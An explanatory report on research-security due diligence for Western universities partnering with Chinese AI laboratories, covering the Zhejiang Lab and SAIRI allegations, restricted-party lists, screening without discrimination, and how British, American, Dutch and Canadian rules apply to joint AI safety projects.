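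In 2021 the journal *Human Genetics* retracted a study in which Chinese and German researchers analyzed DNA profiles from almost 38,000 men in China. In February 2024 *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers after its editors found that the consent documents did not match the research or were not detailed enough.

The editors could act because medical research has a firm rule that a study without valid consent should not be published. In AI research, there is often no comparable consent document to check. A method for tracking objects in video may use no personal data, so researchers can satisfy every consent rule and still help a police force. Retraction is also a limited remedy, because it withdraws the article but can't remove anyone's profile from a police database.

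### Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai institute

The broadest accusation against current AI collaborations appeared in *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, published on 8 December 2025 by the consultancy Strategy Risks and the Human Rights Foundation, a New York advocacy group. The accusation concerns two state-backed laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). According to The Spectator Australia's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025), the researchers searched tens of thousands of publications, grant records and institutional documents from 2020 to 2025.

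NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) reports that the laboratories had published 11,000 papers since 2020, about 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors. Some other news reports describe the 3,000 papers as collaborations with Western researchers. This may overstate the number of Western collaborations, since "overseas" could also include Japan or Singapore.

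The study's strongest evidence concerns the laboratories' connections. Lu Jun, a senior scientist from the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), has directed SAIRI since 2020. CETC, a state defence company, built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines phone data, checkpoint records and camera footage in Xinjiang and flags people for detention. SAIRI works with a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, and in 2024 it signed contracts with iFlytek and SenseTime, more than four years after the United States had listed both. Zhejiang Lab also partners with CETC. It works with six military institutes, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025).

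A university doing human-rights due diligence on SAIRI should have found these ties alarming. The Principles cover possible harm, so the university would not have needed proof that the police had used a particular paper.

The evidence about money needs more care. The Human Rights Foundation names six Western funders that the joint papers acknowledge:

- NSF
- the US National Institutes of Health
- the Pentagon's research agency DARPA
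- the US Office of Naval Research
- UKRI
- the EU's Horizon Europe programme

The study counted 106 acknowledgements of NSF, 13 of which involved SAIRI. Even if each of the 106 came from a different paper, NSF would appear in fewer than 4% of the 3,000 papers. Scientists also usually acknowledge every funder that supported any author, so an NSF acknowledgement may mean only that NSF paid for a Stanford author's time, while Chinese funders paid for the work in Shanghai.

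Co-authorship has similar limits as evidence. It is good evidence that researchers publicly shared credit for a piece of work, but it can't show who taught what to whom, how closely they worked together, or whether a police contractor later used the result. An author may also have changed jobs between doing the research and publishing it, so the institution listed on the paper may not be where the work took place.

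The study's examples vary a great deal. One is a 2024 paper with Carnegie Mellon University on tracking several objects at once, a technique that can follow people through a crowd. Another is AlphaTracker, which American universities developed with SAIRI in 2023. The Human Rights Foundation stresses that AlphaTracker can monitor individuals in crowded settings, but the developers made it to analyse animal behaviour. The possibility that someone might adapt it to people is a much weaker reason to refuse a project than a police force's stated interest in the software.

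The University of Bath case also looks weaker on inspection. The Human Rights Foundation reports that UKRI gave $13 million to CAMERA 2.0, a Bath research centre with Zhejiang Lab as a partner, and that the project focused on gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. CAMERA (2020) listed Zhejiang Lab among its international partners when it announced the project, but it described work for healthcare, sport and the creative industries and did not mention gait recognition. Its other partners included British Athletics, a hospital and Britain's Ministry of Defence. Rehabilitation researchers measure how patients walk without trying to identify them, though the same measurements could help identify people. CAMERA may have studied identification later, but the announcement doesn't support the claim that gait recognition was the project's focus.

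The study's sponsors also differ on how much it proves. The Human Rights Foundation wrote that the collaborations "risk enabling" abuses. Strategy Risks said in a press release, quoted by Fox News, that the collaborations "facilitated human rights abuses". The evidence supports the first claim. Proving the second would require tracing a joint result into a system that the police used, and none of the published examples does so.

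The universities have said little in response to the study. NTD reported that the organisations it named had not responded before publication, and Fox News asked MIT, Harvard and Princeton for comment but printed no reply. Silence on the day a report appears shows little. The closest thing to a defence was a letter from more than 700 academics opposing the SAFE Research Act, which Congress dropped that month. The letter's organiser, the Stanford physicist Steven Kivelson, argued that his work with Chinese colleagues on quantum matter had no military use in the near future. His argument addresses security, so a Uyghur activist could accept it and still object to a project on tracking crowds on human-rights grounds.

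Strategy Risks and the Human Rights Foundation want governments to make human-rights due diligence mandatory, and want universities to disclose all their international partnerships. They also call for safeguards on work with institutions tied to surveillance, and for AI ethics institutes to advise on the risks. They argue that Chinese laboratories now escape checks because these laboratories seldom receive Western grants directly. This has been less true in Britain since 2021, when UKRI began to require checks on collaborators, a year after CAMERA announced its partnership.

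If governments made due diligence mandatory without deciding which findings rule a partner out, universities would only have to ask questions. One possible test comes from the study's argument that Chinese law compels every organisation to share information with the security services. Refusing partners for that reason would exclude every laboratory in China, including those that study crop diseases. A test based on a laboratory's own police contracts, managers and funders would exclude far fewer, but universities would have to identify those ties.

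## How does a university check a Chinese partner?

A university checking a Chinese partner has to find out exactly which organisation it is dealing with, who controls that organisation, who pays for the project and what the partner is likely to do with the results. Searching government lists takes minutes but answers few of these questions. Universities organise these checks differently. The University of Kentucky has a research security team that screens foreign partners against the lists in NSF's July 2026 letter. The University of Edinburgh points its staff to NPSA's checklist, and in June 2026 it was running a two-year project to build due diligence, risk assessment and escalation routes into its normal procedures.

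Suppose a transport researcher at a British university wants to count cyclists at busy junctions, using software that tracks many moving objects in a video at once. An engineer in China emails to offer help developing the software and signs the message "Shanghai AI Institute".

### Which Shanghai institute?

The English name in the email could refer to at least two organisations, so the reviewer first needs the partner's full legal name in Chinese characters, its address and its unified social credit code, the 18-character identifier for an organisation registered in China.

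The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI, 上海人工智能研究院) and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室) are separate bodies, but their Chinese names differ only in the last three characters, which mean "research institute" and "laboratory" respectively. The Strategy Risks study linked SAIRI to Chinese police contractors. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Minhang district government, the Lingang Group and others founded SAIRI, which opened at the city's 2019 AI conference, according to Shen (2024) in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) reported that the city's acting mayor unveiled the Laboratory at the 2020 conference.

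A reviewer who confused the Laboratory with SAIRI might reject the Laboratory because of SAIRI's police ties, or approve SAIRI because of the Laboratory's safety work. The Laboratory studies the dangers of advanced AI, for example in Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of possible Chinese partners for foreign AI safety institutes, ranks the Laboratory among the most promising. The Laboratory still needs its own check, because institutions founded separately can share staff or projects.

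Sources can also disagree about who leads an organisation. The Human Rights Foundation names Lu Jun of the defence company CETC as SAIRI's director, but in April 2024 Shen interviewed Song Haitao as its head. The two may hold different posts. A reviewer who wants to rely on Lu's connection to CETC should establish Lu's role at SAIRI.

### Aliases, lists and parent bodies

Next the reviewer collects the partner's other names. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) identified 45 laboratories that China officially designates as defence laboratories and that had published with American institutions. Most leave the word "defence" out of their English names. Basic internet searches would have exposed many, but not all, of them.

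Some aliases look nothing like the main name. The Federal Register (2025) gives five for Peng Cheng Laboratory, which is on the Entity List. Four are trivial variants, but the fifth is "Shenzhen Provincial Laboratory of Cyberspace Science and Technology". A subsidiary's name can also hide its parent company. CEIAS found eight British partnerships with the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, which makes missiles and rockets. Five had first appeared under other names, such as the Beijing Institute of Aerospace Control Devices.

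The reviewer then searches the restricted-party lists for every name. BIS recommends the Consolidated Screening List, which covers several US lists in one search. It doesn't include the Pentagon's Section 1286 list or British sanctions, so the reviewer needs to search those separately. Reviewers should use live lists, not saved copies. The University of Georgia's *Export Control* page carries a list dated March 2021 and warns that the university's screening software is more current.

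A listing has legal force even if the listed organisation disputes it, so a university has to obey any rule the listing triggers. The university can still consider the objection when it judges the risk. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence called its 2025 addition to the Entity List a "mistake" (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*). Alibaba and Baidu rejected the Pentagon's description of them as Chinese military companies (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*).

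Even if a search on the partner's own name finds nothing, the university still needs to check its parent bodies and joint laboratories. For example, one of SAIRI's founders is Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which the Pentagon added to the Section 1286 list in July 2026. Nearly 200 of SAIRI's researchers hold a second post elsewhere, according to Shen, and many of the university's professors have desks at SAIRI. The engineer who wrote to the transport researcher could therefore work for a listed university without mentioning it. That affiliation wouldn't rule out a British grant, but it could prevent an American researcher with Pentagon funding from being a co-author.

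A search for SAIRI alone could miss that connection. Listing a whole university has the opposite problem, because it includes departments that do no defence work. The Pentagon added Fudan University to the list at the same time as Shanghai Jiao Tong, and Frontado (2026), in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities*, notes that it gave no evidence about individual institutions. However, Kharon, a company that sells risk information, found an interview in a Chinese journal in which a materials scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong described military observers watching the laboratory between 2011 and 2014. The laboratory was developing lightweight parts for an aircraft that could fly at five times the speed of sound. A potential partner has strong reason to be careful with that laboratory, but little reason on this evidence to refuse to work with a children's doctor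 at the university's medical school.

### The China Defence Universities Tracker

Many reviewers look up a particular university in the China Defence Universities Tracker, a database that ASPI launched in November 2019. It covers more than 180 institutions and rates nearly all of them as low, medium, high or very high risk. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* explains that analysts consider how many defence laboratories and defence research topics an institution has, which government agency supervises it, how closely it works with the defence industry and whether anyone has linked it to espionage.

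ASPI also adds other factors case by case. It rates Shanghai University as high risk partly because of the university's links to China's territorial ambitions in the South and East China seas. Those links have little bearing on whether software for counting cyclists could help an army, so a reviewer should read the reasons for a rating as well as the rating. ASPI says its ratings are not an automatic blacklist.

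The Tracker has large gaps. It includes 12 defence conglomerates but not their hundreds or thousands of subsidiaries, and it leaves out private companies that supply the army and police. It doesn't rate the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has more than 140 institutes. The ratings measure closeness to the military and security services, so a low rating is weak evidence about human rights. The individual entries can be more useful on this question, because the Tracker also records universities' partnerships with the Ministry of Public Security on surveillance technology, according to The Strategist's *China’s military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities*.

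ASPI has updated the Tracker monthly for most of 2026, but much of the evidence in it is older. The free version of its *Harbin Institute of Technology* profile is dated 5 September 2025. The profile quotes the Pentagon's advice to use caution with institutions on the Section 1286 list, although Congress has since restricted funding for work with them. Its evidence ranges from 1979, when an American engineer mailed aircraft manuals to Harbin, to May 2025, when a research centre opened. A reviewer should give the recent evidence much more weight.

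Outsiders can't easily check the ratings. ASPI's *Frequently asked questions* page says that most profiles now require a paid licence and only three are free. Some Chinese websites that ASPI cited in 2019 have since disappeared. ASPI says it produces the Tracker independently, but the US State Department supported the original launch. That is a reason to look at the underlying evidence where possible.

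### The Seven Sons of National Defence

Almost every discussion of Chinese partners includes the seven universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence": Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. They are civilian universities, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs them, and they train many of the defence industry's engineers.

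CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, examined where graduates of 45 elite Chinese universities found jobs in 2019. State-owned defence companies hired about 6,000 of them, three quarters from the Seven Sons and the rest, about 1,500, from other universities. CSET concluded that the vast majority of China's civilian universities have some connection to the defence industry. Avoiding the Seven Sons therefore avoids the closest ties, but refusing every partner with any defence tie would rule out nearly all Chinese universities.

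Even a Seven Sons university does civilian work. Harbin Institute of Technology spent about 1.97 billion yuan on defence research in 2018, more than half of its research budget. That still left a large sum for other subjects. In 2025 it opened a joint laboratory with the Polytechnic University of Turin on low-carbon urban renewal. Murphy's *The Seven Sons of National Defense* argues that American universities should be cautious but shouldn't avoid every collaboration with the seven.

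Universities also need to check projects that sound harmless. In 2015 Norway expelled Hu Xiaoxiang, a scientist from China's missile force who was also affiliated with Harbin. Hu's grant was for offshore wind energy, but the authorities decided that the work could help develop hypersonic cruise missiles. ASPI reports that Hu had claimed to come from the "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology", a cover name for the missile force's engineering university. A reviewer who looked only at the subject of the grant would have missed both the possible military use and the cover name.

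### Papers, money and end use

A reviewer can often learn more from the partner's past papers than from its website. The reviewer should search them in English and Chinese for co-authors from military universities, police institutes and defence companies, and look closely at any organisation with a number in its name. Harbin, for example, has worked with the "709 Research Institute" and advertised jobs at the People's Liberation Army's "PLA Unit 63839".

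Stoff and colleagues used this kind of evidence, finding nearly 1,800 articles from January 2019 to July 2025 that American institutions wrote with the 45 defence laboratories. They acknowledge that a paper may report work done several years earlier. One joint paper with a military university in 2019 should lead the university to ask about that paper, while a dozen in the past two years on the subject of the proposed project would be a reason to stop.

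The same papers usually name funders. A grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China is unremarkable, because the foundation pays for so much ordinary science. Money from the police or a defence company is more serious. In its September 2026 alert, MI5 told academics to establish who ultimately funds any Chinese project, so the reviewer should ask the partner in writing who is paying, including anyone whose money arrives through another university. The reviewer can then compare the answer with the award letter and the acknowledgements in earlier papers. If the answer proves false, the university has a reason to end the collaboration.

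Then the reviewer has to judge what the partner will probably do with the results. SAIRI exists largely to turn research into products. By April 2024, more than 20 technology companies had developed in its building, according to Shen. The cyclist software could therefore reach a company that never signed the contract. It could also reach SAIRI's partners in the surveillance industry, iFlytek and SenseTime.

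A specialist in computer vision should make this judgement with the reviewer, because the risk depends on what the project would add to software that anyone can already download. CEIAS recommends that universities have academics who know the subject well lead their safeguards, instead of relying only on broad restrictions.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good check produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a university screens 1,000 proposed partnerships, 20 of which would help a foreign army or police force do harm. The check flags 18 of the 20 harmful partnerships, but it also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones, perhaps because a name resembles one on a list or because another department does defence work.

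| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful partnerships | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless partnerships | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged partnerships, about 16%, are harmful, even though the check sounds 90% accurate. If the university refused all 116, it would lose more than five harmless projects for each harmful one it stopped. Two harmful partnerships would still go ahead, and the university might watch them less closely because they had passed the check.

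A flag should therefore start a closer investigation, except where the law already forbids the project. If each investigation took two days, the 116 would take 232 working days, or about a year of one person's time. A university that can't spare that much staff time will be tempted either to refuse everything its software flags or to approve most of it without investigating.

The university could catch one of the two missed partnerships by making the check stricter, but it would probably flag more harmless ones too. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed partnership could do. Delaying 100 harmless projects for a fortnight might be justified if it keeps guidance software from a missile maker, but cancelling them would be much harder to justify.

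### Conditions for going ahead

After the investigation, the university can approve the project, refuse it or approve it with conditions. If the legal position is unclear or the evidence conflicts, the reviewer should pass the decision to someone senior who doesn't benefit from the project. In Britain, the reviewer can also ask the government's advice team. The table applies the usual mitigations to the cyclist project.

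| Condition | What it would do | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | Stops the partner from suppressing results or keeping them for itself | Police or soldiers using the published method |
| Separate data | Keeps British street footage on British servers, while the partner works with artificial scenes | The partner running the finished software on its own footage |
| Access limits | Lets only named people see the unpublished code they need | Those people passing on what they have learned |
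| Ban on military or police end use | Makes it a breach of contract to supply the software to either | Secret use, or use by a company that never signed |
| Exit clause | Lets the university leave if the partner's owner, funder or legal status changes | The partner keeping what it already has |

The conditions can work against each other. A ban on police use does little once the team has published the code, but keeping the code secret would give up the openness that makes academic research easier to defend. In the United States, a project can also lose its fundamental-research exemption if its work is kept secret. The conditions are also hard to enforce. A British university may never learn that a Shanghai company has copied its software, and would struggle to do much about it in a Chinese court.

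Mitigation works best when the university can withhold whatever creates the danger, such as patient records or a laboratory key, and works badly when the danger is the research result itself. If the partner is SAIRI, the cyclist project has this second problem, because a surveillance company would want a better way to track moving objects. The university would have good grounds to refuse to develop the software jointly. It could instead offer to compare finished cyclist counts from the two cities, which would give the partner no new tracking method.

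### Checking people without discriminating

Most of the procedure concerns organisations, but some individual researchers have concealed who employs them. According to ASPI, the Chinese army sent more than 2,500 scientists to train and work in universities abroad between 2007 and 2017, some under civilian cover. Universities therefore have a reason to check individuals' employers and funders. Treating Chinese nationality as a warning sign is unjustified, because those scientists were a tiny fraction of the Chinese students and academics who went abroad in that decade. It would flag nearly every harmless Chinese applicant and, as Bruins argued in the Netherlands, miss recruits from other countries.

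Governments sometimes screen by nationality anyway. A 2020 US proclamation barred certain Chinese students with links to the military, and that September the State Department confirmed it had revoked more than 1,000 visas, many from people with ties to Harbin and other defence universities. A Canadian with the same Harbin degree would have been unaffected. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme also exempts some nationalities. Universities have to follow that scheme by law, but a university that invents its own test for Chinese applicants risks breaking the Equality Act 2010, which treats nationality and ethnic origin as aspects of race.

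A rule that never mentions nationality can also discriminate. Screening software usually compares names in the Latin alphabet, where many different Chinese names look identical. A researcher named Zhang Wei is therefore far more likely than one named Guadalupe Fernández to be wrongly matched with someone in a military laboratory. Reviewers can prevent most of these errors by comparing Chinese characters, employers and publication records before they contact a researcher's head of department.

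To screen fairly, a university should ask everyone who wants the same access the same questions about their current posts, funding and obligations to a foreign state. Place of birth and family name should play no part, and an old degree should count for much less than a current post. ASPI says the Tracker isn't "a tool for profiling individuals", so a university's rating can't replace evidence about one of its graduates. Anyone facing refusal should see the evidence where the law allows, have a chance to correct it and be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the decision. The university should also compare refusal rates by nationality, since a pattern may appear only across hundreds of cases.

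These safeguards also help security. CEIAS notes that many Chinese students in Britain already face racism and pressure from their own government. If Chinese officials tell a student to copy a laboratory's files, the student is more likely to report it to a university that hasn't treated them as a suspect.

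## Which joint AI safety projects fall under these rules?

A joint AI safety project is research that people in different countries do together to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm by accident or misuse. None of the main rules in Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, the EU or Canada exempts such projects, so they go through the same checks as other AI research. The outcome depends on the partner, the source of the money and whether the team shares anything it hasn't published. Most conversations and many open papers with Chinese partners can go ahead, but secret tests of what a dangerous model can do are much harder to share.

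### No exemption for safety research

A protective aim doesn't exempt research from Canada's list of sensitive research areas. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the ministry that publishes the list, includes machine learning and natural language processing, with no exception for work that makes them safer. It also includes cyber defence tools and medical countermeasures against biological and chemical threats, whose purpose is protection. The ministry doesn't treat research in these areas as a concern on its own, and its *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023) strongly encourages such research with "likeminded" partners. The policy restricts a safety project only when someone on it has ties to a listed institution.

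In the United States, neither NSF's July 2026 letter nor the SIRA Act mentions AI safety. The closest either comes to an exemption is the SIRA Act's waiver, which a safety team could seek by showing that its purpose was essential and that no other partner was suitable.

Applicants to Responsible AI UK, Britain's national research programme on responsible AI, get no lighter treatment. Anyone who wants to include a foreign university or company in a funding application must first complete a version of the NPSA checklist. The programme says Trusted Research covers ethics and integrity as well as export control, intellectual property and checks on partners, so applicants can raise human-rights concerns in the same process. Applicants with doubts should contact their own university's Trusted Research team.

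The researcher still judges the risk first, but the funder also learns the result. In the application form for the programme's 2023 international partnerships, UKRI (2023) told applicants to report the checklist's outcome and describe how they would mitigate any problems, particularly if they planned to include foreign collaborators. An applicant who wanted to study a chatbot's errors with a Chinese university might report that a civilian science foundation funds the Chinese group, and promise to share only models that anyone can download. UKRI could then question the plan before awarding any money, although it would be relying on the applicant's account of the partner.

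### From a conversation to a shared laboratory

Researchers in China and elsewhere already work together on AI safety. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing began convening the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of senior scientists. The first meeting was in England, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Discussing published ideas does not require an export licence, and the conditions on public grants do not apply if a foundation pays for the meeting.

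A host's legal status can change soon after a meeting. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory, co-hosted the March 2024 dialogue. A year later the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, one of 80 additions announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). The department listed BAAI because it had helped develop AI models and advanced chips for Chinese military use, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. American scientists could still attend another dialogue at BAAI and discuss published work, but they would probably need a licence to give BAAI unpublished software.

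Many of these meetings end in a joint statement. At the Beijing dialogue, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 is longer and more technical. It lists research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. More than 100 researchers contributed to the list, including some from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

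Writing a list of priorities could count as collaboration even though the list gives nobody a controlled technology. The U.S. SIRA Act would count co-authorship of technical reports and other research outputs that form part of a federally funded award. An American professor who helped a colleague from a listed university draft such a list as part of work under a federal grant could breach the Act. The same professor could write it in their own time without federal money.

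Co-authored papers range from policy arguments to technical work. Yao, Zhang and another Tsinghua professor, Lan Xue, joined Bengio and others in a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Researchers at Peking University led a long technical survey of AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) in 2023, with co-authors at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Export controls seldom affect either kind of work, because it is meant for everyone to read. Funders' rules affect it much more, because those rules depend on where the authors work and what grants they hold.

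A foreign team can use public code or data without collaborating with the group that released it. For example, anyone may download BeaverTails, a collection of harmful and harmless chatbot answers that a Peking University group released in 2023. But if the teams share a private folder of test questions, each upload may be an export.

A joint laboratory is the closest form of cooperation and can break the most rules. Under Canada's policy, people are affiliated with any organisation that employs or appoints them, or where they conduct research. The policy counts software, databases and laboratory access as in-kind support. A Canadian safety researcher who spent a term at a joint laboratory in a listed university and used its computers for free would therefore have a disqualifying tie, even without a salary or title.

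### Which Chinese institutions are on the lists?

The Pentagon's Section 1286 list and Canada's list of named research organisations were both made specifically for research funding. The table gives the status of institutions that work on AI safety or that readers may confuse with those that do. The American entries come from the University of Pittsburgh's copy of the July 2026 list, *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, which the university tells its staff to check against the Pentagon's original. The Canadian entries come from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024).

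| Institution | Section 1286 list, July 2026 | Canadian list, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Only its Center for International Security and Strategy | No |
| Peking University | No | No |
| Beihang University | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | No |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | No | No |
| Fudan University | Yes | No |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Yes | No |
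| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes, with "select affiliates" | Two of its institutes |
| Zhejiang Lab | No | No |

The Canadian column may be out of date. OpenSanctions' *[CA-NRO] Named Research Organizations JSON* showed 156 entities on the Canadian list in August 2026, well above the number in the original. Some of the extra entries may be alternative names, but applicants still have to check the current list. In a briefing note, the Government of Canada (2024) called it "highly possible" that a later version would include other high-risk institutions.

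Neither column covers the Entity List. Beihang has been on that list for more than two decades, and the Commerce Department added BAAI, which is on neither of the lists in the table, in March 2025. The department adds names throughout the year, so a team should search the live list for every partner before signing anything or sending any files.

Unusually, the part of Tsinghua on the Section 1286 list is a think tank, the Center for International Security and Strategy. It has held unofficial talks with American experts, including some from the Brookings Institution, on military uses of AI. The Pentagon's funding ban concerns fundamental research, so it shouldn't stop privately funded talks about keeping AI away from nuclear weapons. An American university might still decline to host them. Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* reports that the Pentagon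 has warned universities that research collaborations with listed institutions could "negatively impact their eligibility" for future federal funding.

The entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences is harder to interpret. The Pentagon names the academy and ten of its bodies, including the Institute of Computing Technology, but not the Institute of Automation in Beijing, where some staff work on AI safety and governance. The phrase "select affiliates" suggests that unnamed institutes are outside the list, but a cautious university lawyer could argue that the academy's own listing covers them.

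### An open paper with Tsinghua

Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers. In this hypothetical project, a university team outside China and a computer science group at Tsinghua study why a freely downloadable language model makes up facts. They publish the paper and all their code.

A British university could normally approve the project because the model is already public and the drafts and unfinished code the two groups exchange are unlikely to be on the export control list. If UKRI pays, the university must keep evidence that it checked the Tsinghua group and should expect enhanced due diligence from UKRI. If a private foundation pays, UKRI's conditions do not apply, but export law and the National Security Act still do.

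The Section 1286 list would not stop an American team either, even one with Pentagon money, because the computer science group is not part of the listed think tank. NSF's planned ban would not apply unless another of its twelve lists named the group.

The Dutch team's university would assess the project itself and could ask the Contact Point for advice. Nobody would have to go through state screening, because the minister has dropped the 2025 bill.

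In Canada, the team has to decide whether the paper would "advance" machine learning or only use it. Interpretability researchers are trying to discover something new about how models work, and the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* tells applicants to lean towards caution, so this team should declare that it is advancing a sensitive area. The team could still get the grant if Tsinghua is not on the current list.

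The answers diverge if the partner is at Beihang instead.

| Who pays the team outside China | Co-author at Tsinghua | Co-author at Beihang |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Can proceed within export law and sanctions | Can proceed within export law and sanctions, though the university may refuse |
| UKRI | The university checks the partner and keeps a record | The same duty, with much stronger reasons to refuse or limit the work |
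| Dutch public funder | The university decides | The university decides, and should take the military ties into account |
| Canadian research council | Eligible if Tsinghua is not on the current list | Ineligible if the paper advances machine learning |
| NSF | The planned ban would not apply on the Section 1286 list alone | Still possible in early December 2026, but not once the ban takes effect |
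| Pentagon | Possible, subject to case-by-case review | The Pentagon cannot fund it |

The Canadian rule covers writing the paper as well as running the experiments. Publishing with a Beihang professor doesn't make a Canadian researcher affiliated with Beihang, but including that professor on a paper from a sensitive grant could breach the grant's conditions. Officials make an exception for people who change jobs. If a student helped with the experiments in Toronto, stopped work on the project and then joined Beihang, the team can still credit the student as an author for the earlier work. The Canadian researcher could also write a separate paper with the Beihang professor without federal money, if the professor had no access to the grant-funded research.

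American teams also have to consider timing, because a paper that takes two years could start under the present case-by-case review and finish under the ban. Steptoe notes that funders often apply new requirements only to new proposals and some continuations, but that NSF could also ask grant recipients to confirm their compliance periodically or certify it when they request payments.

Even a project with Tsinghua can fall under these rules because of its Chinese funding or a Chinese co-author's second job. A grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China would raise little concern in Britain, but if the ultimate funder were the China General Technology Research Institute, the British team would have to review the project at once and take legal advice about the National Security Act. An American team could have a problem if a co-author also worked at Zhipu AI. The Commerce Department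 put that company, which grew out of Tsinghua, on the Entity List in January 2025, so NSF's ban would cover its employees.

Free computing time from Alibaba would be a less obvious problem. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its Section 1260H list in June 2026, and The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* explains that the listing imposes no immediate sanctions. The project would therefore remain lawful if privately funded. But NSF plans to bar senior researchers from accepting research support from restricted entities. If those entities include companies on the Section 1260H list, an American professor who accepted the computing time could not hold an NSF grant, even for a different project.

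### A secret test with Shanghai AI Laboratory

The second hypothetical project would test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A university team and Shanghai AI Laboratory would write the questions together and run them on models from both countries. They would keep the questions secret because a developer who saw them could train a model to give harmless answers to those questions alone, and because some of the questions might help an attacker.

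Keeping the questions secret is good practice, but an American team that agrees not to publish them loses the fundamental-research exemption for them, and the British exemptions don't cover secret questions with a practical purpose. Each team would need an export lawyer to review the material before sending any of it to Shanghai.

Whether a licence is needed would vary from one test question to the next. A question that checks whether a model refuses a plainly dangerous request may contain nothing controlled, but detailed instructions for producing a listed pathogen could need a licence, and so could some software for breaking into networks. British exporters also need a licence for unlisted technology if they know or suspect that it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The researchers' good intentions wouldn't remove these requirements, because the controls also depend on what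 the recipient could do with the material.

Replacing a public funder with a private one therefore removes the funder's conditions but not the licensing requirement, which applies to unfunded work too. The British team would also have to consider section 3 of the National Security Act, since a collection of tested ways into computer networks could be useful to a foreign intelligence service. The researchers should consult the government's advice team before writing the first question.

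A Dutch university would be subject to the EU's export controls and have to weigh the project under the national guidelines. It would probably need a decision from its board, because both the subject and the partner require careful assessment.

Canada's funding rule may allow the project despite its danger. The test would probably advance cyber security or synthetic biology, both of which are on the sensitive list. But Shanghai AI Laboratory wasn't on the January 2024 list of institutions, and if that hasn't changed, the rule doesn't prevent a federal grant. The team would still need any export permits. If a company joined as a partner, for example to provide its newest model, some federal programmes would also require a risk assessment form covering both the research and the partner, according to the Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies*.

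The Laboratory's links to other institutions matter more in the United States. It trains doctoral students jointly with several universities, including Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, which are both on the Section 1286 list but were not on Canada's 2024 list. If a member of the Shanghai team also worked for Shanghai Jiao Tong, that affiliation could rule out Pentagon funding, and later NSF funding, for an American team, while a Canadian team with the same colleague remained eligible.

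The teams could avoid most of the licensing problem by not exchanging test questions. Each could write its own test, run it on the same downloadable models and publish the scores. They would learn whether two independent tests identify the same models as dangerous, and neither would receive the other's hazardous material. They couldn't check each other's questions for mistakes, so conflicting scores would be harder to explain. Sharing only the results is still the approach most likely to pass legal review in all four countries.

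### A misuse detector with Zhejiang Lab

A misuse detector reads people's conversations with an AI system and flags those that suggest a crime. In the third invented project, a university team and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou would train one to recognise fraud and attempts to build weapons. AI companies need tools like this. But developers train the detector on labelled examples, so someone could retrain it to flag religious teaching or criticism of the government.

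That possibility is serious because the partner is Zhejiang Lab, which the Human Rights Foundation describes as a state-backed laboratory embedded in China's surveillance apparatus. A university that followed the UN Guiding Principles would have strong reasons to refuse to build the detector with the lab, even without proof that the police wanted it.

Yet the project could pass the list checks in North America. Zhejiang Lab is on neither the Section 1286 list nor Canada's 2024 list. Unless it is on another list, the planned NSF ban would not apply, and a Canadian research council could fund the work even though natural language processing is a sensitive area. The NSF ban would cover only entities that officials have already listed, although John Moolenaar, who introduced the SIRA Act, praised it for covering those that are "national security risks or human rights abusers", as Quaggin reports.

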